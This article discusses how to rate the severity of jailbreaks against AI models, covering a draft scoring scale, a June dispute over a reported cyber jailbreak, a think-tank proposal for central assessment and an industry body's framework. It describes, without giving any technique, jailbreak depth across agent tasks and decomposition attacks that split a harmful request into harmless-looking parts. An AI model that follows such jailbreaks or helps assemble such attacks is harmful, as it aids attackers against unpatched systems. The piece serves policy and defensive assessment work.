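Comparing a model with the tools already available is a sensible way to decide whether to withdraw that model, because people would still have Log4Shell without it. The comparison works less well for judging an industry. Suppose six companies release models one after another, and each model raises the share of flaws that a beginner can find by five percentage points over the last. Each adds only five points to what was already available, but together they add 30. Two developers whose models gain the same new ability at about the same time could also each cite the other's model as the existing tool.

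A rating is useful only with a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. The list should also mark any tools that need jailbreaks of their own, because an answer that a rival model gives only after a difficult attack is not as readily available as one from a free scanner. A jailbreak that provides no uplift can still lead to harm, since an attacker can use a well-known flaw against anyone who hasn't fixed it.

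Applying the scale to the June case doesn't settle the dispute, but it would have shown both sides that they needed to test whether weaker models could do everything the technique unlocked. If weaker models could, as Anthropic claims, the capability gain is about zero and Amazon's finding is CJS-0. If the technique could have drawn out abilities that only Mythos-class models had, the score would be much higher.

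### Who should do the scoring?

A developer can usually assess a jailbreak faster than anyone else because it has the logs, the model and the engineers, but it also has an interest in a low rating. The rule against lowering a level applies only once there is a score, and a zero on the axis that requires the most judgement ends the process. Anthropic's partners have commercial interests too. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, though it still reported the flaw.

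While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposed a different arrangement in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each one, test it on models from across the industry and judge its severity. They would consider how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting content is, how many people could obtain the technique, and its *depth*, meaning whether it works for a single message, a conversation or a long agent task. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, though it can matter a good deal. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but took days to extend it to agent tasks.

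Government assessors could also be biased. The administration was already in a long dispute with Anthropic when it issued the June order. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the company's choice of Moussouris had made things worse because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat". Whoever scores a jailbreak could publish its score on each axis and the models used for comparison, which would let others check the result without revealing the technique.

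### Small findings that combine

Some jailbreaks that are minor on their own become serious when combined. Suppose one technique gets a model to find flaws in a certain kind of program, and another gets it to write attack code for a flaw that someone has already described. Each covers only part of an attack, but someone with both may be able to carry out all of it. The draft allows assessors to raise a jailbreak's level when it combines with other unresolved findings and the combined risk is materially worse.

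It's not clear how this fits with the rule about zero gain. If existing tools can do each part separately, both findings score zero and the assessment stops before anyone considers the combination. But a model that does both quickly might still save an attacker weeks. A decomposition attack raises the same problem, since each answer can be harmless by itself. It would be safer to check for combinations before closing a finding as CJS-0.

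Someone also has to know about both findings. Two researchers may report them to different companies, and neither would see the whole attack. Collecting reports centrally, as CNAS suggests, would help whichever scale the assessors used.

### Since July

Anthropic presented its scale as an early draft and asked for criticism. It also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

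In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it grades jailbreaks by the capability they add, their scope and how easily someone could deploy them, much like the July draft. It is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. That system's base score describes the flaw itself and stays the same over time, but assessors would have to keep revising a jailbreak's capability gain because it depends on what other tools can do. The Forum's system is still a proposal, and it comes from the industry whose products it would rate.
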